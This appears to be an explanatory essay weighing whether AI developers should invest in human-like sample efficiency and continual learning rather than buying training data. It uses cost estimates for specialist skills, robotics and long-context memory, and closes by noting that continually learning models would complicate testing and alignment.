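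Spending on data has helped produce models that write most of Anthropic's new code and have solved famous problems in mathematics, even though they still learn inefficiently in training. Buying data clearly works for skills that many customers want, and a company that spends $1 billion on it has little reason to gamble $100 billion on making it unnecessary. The case for more efficient learning therefore rests mainly on skills for which nobody can buy enough data.

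### Where data stays scarce

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that AI developers have so far concentrated on a small part of the economy. It matches 29 public benchmarks to the tasks that make up American jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations include a task with at least five test questions. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests and training data, so it benefits from pointing out gaps. Companies also train on private data that the map doesn't include, and models can often do work that nobody has tested.

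Training a model for a rare speciality can still pay off, because each use may save far more than $5. If a model saves a specialist $200 each time, $50 million of training pays for itself after 250,000 uses. If the world has 300 such specialists and each uses the model ten times a week, that takes under two years. Finding enough experts to teach the model may be harder than raising the money. By Patel's account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, so the company might have to hire nearly everyone in the field.

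A firm's own practices are another difficult case, because the firm may be the only customer for the lesson and may not want to share its records with an AI company. If 200 employees each use a skill five times a day and save $5 each time, they save $1.25 million over 250 working days, so the $1.36 million lesson pays for itself in a little over a year. A firm with 20 such employees would need about 11 years, and its procedures would probably change long before then.

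Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that firms can adapt a capable open model with a fraction of the resources that frontier training takes. He is advertising a service, but his reasoning is sound because the firm doesn't have to pay for the pretraining. More firms can therefore afford to train a model for their own work. Starting from an open model doesn't help much, though, when a firm has only a few dozen examples of the work, as it might with an unusual kind of contract.

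In some fields, experiments are so slow that money can't make up for inefficient learning. A plant breeder who gets one harvest a year can grow thousands of plots at once, but has to wait for the results before choosing the next cross. A learner that needs a hundred rounds of results would take a century, compared with ten years for one that needs ten rounds. Running more copies of the learner doesn't make the harvest come sooner. A good simulator would help, but building one takes data from real plants.

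Robotics combines several of these problems. If an operator costs $30 an hour, a million hours of demonstrations cost $30 million, which AI companies can easily afford. But the millions of hours developers already have haven't been enough for open-ended work. Tesla's roughly 330 million hours of driving would have cost about $10 billion at the same wage, but its customers supplied them on trips they were taking anyway. A household robot company can't collect data this way until its robots are useful enough for people to buy.

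Patel thinks that robotics would already be an industry worth tens of trillions of dollars if machines learned as efficiently as people. Hardware, safety and the price of robots would probably limit it too, so better learning might not be enough. Still, robotics shows the limits of Lambert's strategy more clearly than office work does, because much of language models' success comes from trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons, and there is no comparable record of how to move.

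### Could notes replace learning on the job?

A new employee improves by absorbing how a firm works. Lambert argued in 2025 that AI systems could get much the same benefit from long contexts and better memory, without a new way of learning. He saw the task as building systems that give a model the right information. All his newsletter posts came to about 500,000 tokens, which fit in an existing model's context. He expected that by 2027 such systems would seem to adapt rapidly.

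Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with language models for his podcast. He had the models tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated their work 5 out of 10. It bothered him more that he couldn't coach them as he would a person. He could rewrite the prompt, but their work improved far less than he would expect an employee's to.

Storing everything in context quickly takes up a lot of memory. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Llama 3 70B uses, Lambert's 500,000 tokens take up 160 gigabytes, slightly more than an H200 chip holds. An employee who takes in 2,000 words an hour for 2,000 working hours a year takes in about 5.3 million tokens. Storing those would require 1,700 gigabytes, the memory of about 12 such chips. Newer designs store context more compactly, but a system doing an experienced employee's job would still have to choose what to keep.

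Models have become much better at choosing. The best ones now use written notes to improve at an unfamiliar board game nearly as much as people do, which favours Lambert's prediction. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia, because nothing in context outlasts the conversation. Saved notes work well for facts and rules, such as which clients want their invoices in euros, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, such as sensing that a negotiation is about to fail.

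The start-up Engram is trying to put a team's knowledge into a model's parameters. Its founders want the model to know a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Experts disagree about how soon this will work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

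If most jobs need only facts and rules that fit into notes, long contexts will provide enough learning on the job, and Lambert's strategy will cover most office work. Long contexts probably won't be enough for robots, or for jobs that depend on judgement built up over years. Nobody has measured how much of the economy depends on each kind of work.

### A bet on software engineers

In June, Patel wrote that he would be willing to bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was at the time, largely because AI makes them more useful. He counts software engineering among the jobs with too many unfamiliar problems for models to do without people, although it is often described as the first profession that AI will replace.

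To settle the bet, someone would have to define demand, which could mean the number of jobs, the number of vacancies or total pay. Higher demand would require companies to build much more software. If AI did 80% of the work on each project, a project would need a fifth as many human hours, so companies would have to take on more than five times as many projects to employ more engineers.

The bet tests Patel's forecast about work better than his explanation for it. Demand could rise even if sample efficiency isn't the obstacle, because customers might want much more software once it became cheap, and companies might want people to decide what to build and take responsibility for it. A fall in demand would count against Patel's view of the job, unless a recession caused it or someone had solved sample efficiency by then.

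### What success would be worth

World output is about $128 trillion a year. If human-like sample efficiency raised it by 1%, the gain would be $1.28 trillion a year. Ignoring growth and interest, research that cost $1 trillion would pay for itself in about nine months, and research that cost $100 trillion would do so in 78 years. If output rose by 10% instead, the $100 trillion would take about eight years to recover. The gain includes only the improvement over what existing methods would have achieved, so it is smaller if Lambert is right about how far those methods will go.

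The chance of failure matters as much as the price. If a $1 trillion programme had a 10% chance of success, success would have to be worth more than $10 trillion. At $1.28 trillion a year, the gains would take about eight years to reach that amount. The programme could be a bad investment for the company that pays for it even if it is good for the world, because a learning method may fit on a page and competitors could copy it. Google published the transformer, for example, and others have made much of the profit from it.

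Laboratories can pursue more than one strategy, however. The four companies that planned to spend $650 billion this year could put 1% of it, or $6.5 billion, into sample efficiency. That is more than the start-ups working on new ways of learning have raised between them, and spending it would hardly slow down the work on existing models. Lambert's objection is much weaker against spending a few billion to look for a promising method than against spending trillions before anyone has one.

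Success could also create problems beyond the expense of the research. Lambert warned in 2025 against wishing for systems that learn directly from the people around them. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) explains that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model. If 100,000 firms each had a copy that kept learning, a developer would have to find a way to check 100,000 changing models, rather than testing one before release as it does now.
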